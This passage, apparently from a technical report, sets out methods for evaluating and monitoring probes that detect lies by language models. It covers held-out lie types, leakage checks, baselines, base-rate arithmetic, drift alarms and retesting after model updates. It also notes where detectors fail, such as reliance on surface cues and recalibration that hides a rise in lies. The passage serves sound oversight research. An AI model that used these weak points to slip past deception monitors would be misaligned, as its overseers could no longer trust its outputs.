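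Developers of lie detectors should hold out some lie types, prompt families (prompts built from the same template or by the same generator) and models from training. Testing on one of these changes at a time helps show which one causes a failure. A final test should combine all three, because a detector may work on a new kind of lie in a familiar prompt but fail when the prompt is also new.

**Separate environments for tuning.** *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research on testing language systems, warns that repeatedly using the same development and test sets leads to overfitting. Tuning a probe on data similar to its training data can also cause problems. Von Klinski and colleagues chose each probe's layer by its AUROC on examples held out from that probe's training data. For two of the older probes, this method would have selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in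 Llama 3.3 70B. They instead chose the layers for those two using a separate role-play dataset, which gave the probes an advantage and selected layers 22 and 36.

Developers should choose the layer, the tokens to average over and any penalty weight in a tuning environment that differs from both the training data and the final test. If they change the detector after seeing a final test result, that test has become tuning data and they need a new one.

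### What twelve lie types can show

Suppose developers test a detector on 12 lie types drawn at random from all the types it might encounter, with 500 transcripts of each. They set a pass mark in advance, such as catching at least half of the lies at a fixed threshold, and the detector passes on all 12 types.

If a share f of all types would fail, the chance that 12 random types all pass is

(1 − f)^12

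If a share f of types would fail, the chance that 12 types drawn at random all pass is (1 − f)^12. This equals 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.22, so the 95% upper bound on the share of types that would fail is still 22%. Although the test used 6,000 transcripts, the sample size for this bound is 12. More transcripts of these types would make each type's result more precise but wouldn't show whether the detector works on other types.

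Lowering the bound to 10% would take 29 types without a failure, and lowering it to 5% would take 59. If one of the 12 types failed, the bound would rise to 34%.

Even the 22% bound is optimistic for most real tests, because researchers use the lie types they have thought of and can elicit rather than a random sample. Some types may also be near-duplicates. If the 12 were equivalent to six independent ones, the bound would be 39%.

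### Looking for cues that leak the label

A simple check is to train a classifier on features that should not reveal the label. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six surface features, including length, hedging and number of negations, to predict whether answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, were correct. The AUROC was 0.715, or 0.641 without the negation count. A lie detector that scored 0.72 on such data might be relying only on surface features like these.

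Developers should run the same check on the system prompt alone, and on any label for the dataset or model that a transcript came from. If one of these predicts the label, they can test the detector on examples where the cue is constant. Goyal and colleagues did this for lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Their detectors had these AUROCs on all replies and on the subset in which every reply is a denial:

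| Model | All replies | Denials only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.559 | 0.623 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.678 | 0.689 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.624 |

Qwen's detector looked by far the best until the comparison was limited to denials. Its score then dropped by much more than the standard error, which is about 0.04 because the Qwen subset has only 47 honest replies.

A stricter test reverses the cue that a detector may rely on. Besides the formatting test described earlier, von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which worked examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, so that a false answer became more likely than a true one. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.399 on this test for Llama. In another test, the model played a character who privately held a false belief, and the role-play probe scored 0.640. Every older probe failed at least one of the three tests.

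Random directions in the activations are another useful control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them to check a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary chats, and found AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, the best random direction did nearly as well as the probe. The spread of the scores matters more than their mean, which should be about 0.5 on any dataset because a random direction is as likely as its opposite.

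### Baselines

**A text-only classifier** trained on the same examples shows how much the activations add. Goyal and colleagues made this comparison on familiar lies, with the largest probe and the most data. Their detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.863 using only the text of the question and reply. Adding word probabilities raised this to 0.904, adding activations from one late layer raised it to 0.981, and adding five more layers raised it to 0.993.

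Comparing the detector with a prompted model shows whether the detector is worth building. The prompted model should receive the same information that a monitor would have in deployment. For example, if the system prompt contains an instruction to lie, a monitor that reads the prompt can succeed without judging the reply.

**A probe trained on target data** helps explain why a transferred probe fails. If the target-trained probe works, the original probe probably learned the wrong rule from its training data. If both fail, the signal may be absent from that layer or too complex for a linear probe. The target-trained probe needs the same leakage checks as the original.

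### How probe size and data affect an audit

Goyal and colleagues studied how much an outside auditor gains from more access to a model, more data and more computing power. They varied the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and the size of each block of the detector from 1,186 to 30,000 parameters, and ran every combination 64 times. The table shows the average change in AUROC from the smallest value to the largest, both on the type of lie used in training and on new types.

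| What the detector reads | Larger detector, familiar lies | Larger detector, new lies | More data, familiar lies | More data, new lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.029 | +0.018 | +0.169 | +0.010 |
| Text and word probabilities | +0.032 | +0.028 | +0.185 | +0.033 |
| Also six layers of activations | +0.014 | +0.029 | +0.053 | −0.027 |

Averaged over all levels of access, a detector 25 times as large scored 0.030 higher on new lies and 0.023 higher on familiar ones. The gain was consistent but small compared with the increase needed, from 0.67 to 0.99.

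The effect of more data, mentioned earlier, varied by model and test set. With access to activations, AUROC on new lies fell in seven of the eleven combinations, by as much as 0.157, and rose in the other four, by up to 0.072.

The experiment does not show what more varied data would do. By 3,000 transcripts, the training sample included every available statement, so much of the extra data was more replies to the same statements. All the training lies were also of one type.

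The detectors standardise each input using its mean and spread in the training data, as an auditor could in practice. Using its mean and spread in the new data instead changed AUROC by up to 0.11 for a single model. Auditors should therefore report which data they used to calculate the mean and spread.

### Thresholds and reporting

Developers should set the threshold using honest replies from the tuning environments and not change it afterwards. For each held-out environment, they should report the share of lies caught, the share of honest replies flagged, and the AUROC. They should give the worst result alongside the mean, because the mean can look good even when the detector misses almost every lie of one type.

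The worst result should have an interval around it, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Similarly, the best of several runs tends to be too high. For example, with text alone, Goyal and colleagues' best run on Mistral scored 0.806, while the mean of all 64 runs was 0.777.

At the FAR.AI workshop, 12 participants considered it essential to document how detectors transfer between distributions, and three considered it desirable. Seven considered it essential for papers to state the intended balance between false alarms and misses, five considered it desirable, and two considered it neither. One participant suggested requiring this only for deployed detectors, where the balance has direct consequences.

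Tyagi and Heimersheim report the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate alongside AUROC, using test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Neither measure shows how many flags would be correct when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. A million replies would produce:

| | Replies | Flagged |
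|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding 95 lies. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take at least about 30,000 honest replies, even if the detector flagged none of them.

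### After release

Developers can monitor activations and scores for drift without labels. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* describes a suitable alarm, called a conformal martingale, which it uses in training rather than to monitor lie detectors. For each new example, the method measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the examples so far and ranks that distance against the others. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets that the ranks are not equally likely and raises an alarm if its winnings grow too large.

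In a simple version, the capital starts at 1, grows by half when the new distance ranks in the top half, and shrinks by half when it ranks in the bottom half. Without drift, its expected value stays at 1. An alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding if the replies all come independently from the same distribution. If 80% of new replies rank in the top half after a change, the capital typically reaches 100 within about 25 replies.

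Live traffic rarely meets that condition, since weekday users may ask different questions from weekend users. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Activations can also drift in directions that don't affect the probe's scores, so developers should track the scores separately. Neither check can detect a change in how the inputs relate to lying if the inputs themselves look the same.

Rerunning a fixed set of labelled test conversations helps developers find out why a detector's scores have shifted. If the scores on the test set have shifted too, something in the model or the monitoring software has changed. If only the scores on live traffic have shifted, the traffic is the more likely cause.

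**Audited samples.** Reviewers can estimate the share of correct flags by checking a random sample of them. Missed lies are much harder to find. In the example above, the detector misses five lies among roughly 990,000 unflagged replies, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.05. Reviewers should sample more heavily just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Developers can also insert conversations with known lies into the traffic, but this measures detection only for the kinds of lie they insert. Some lies leave no evidence in the transcript, so reviewers may also have to ask the model the same question in a neutral setting.

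**Recalibration.** Developers who reset the threshold after a shift should use replies whose honesty they have checked. Some may instead assume that nearly all recent replies are honest and set the detector to always flag 1% of them. If lies then rose to 2% of replies, the detector could catch at most half of them, and the share of replies flagged would stay at 1%, hiding the increase. Developers also need some labelled lies to check that the detector still ranks lies above honest replies.

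**Model updates.** Developers should retest a detector after every model update. They should check the labels first, because the new model may hold different beliefs, and then test both the old probe and one refitted to the new model. Jayabahu shows why they need both, using 14 system prompts on a single version of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

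A refitted probe is sometimes safer than a frozen one. In another test, where the model had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt, frozen probes scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Developers should run both probes on the same held-out lies. If the frozen probe still ranks them well, it may need only a new threshold. If only the refitted probe works, it should replace the frozen one. If neither works, the updated model needs another form of monitoring until a better detector is ready.
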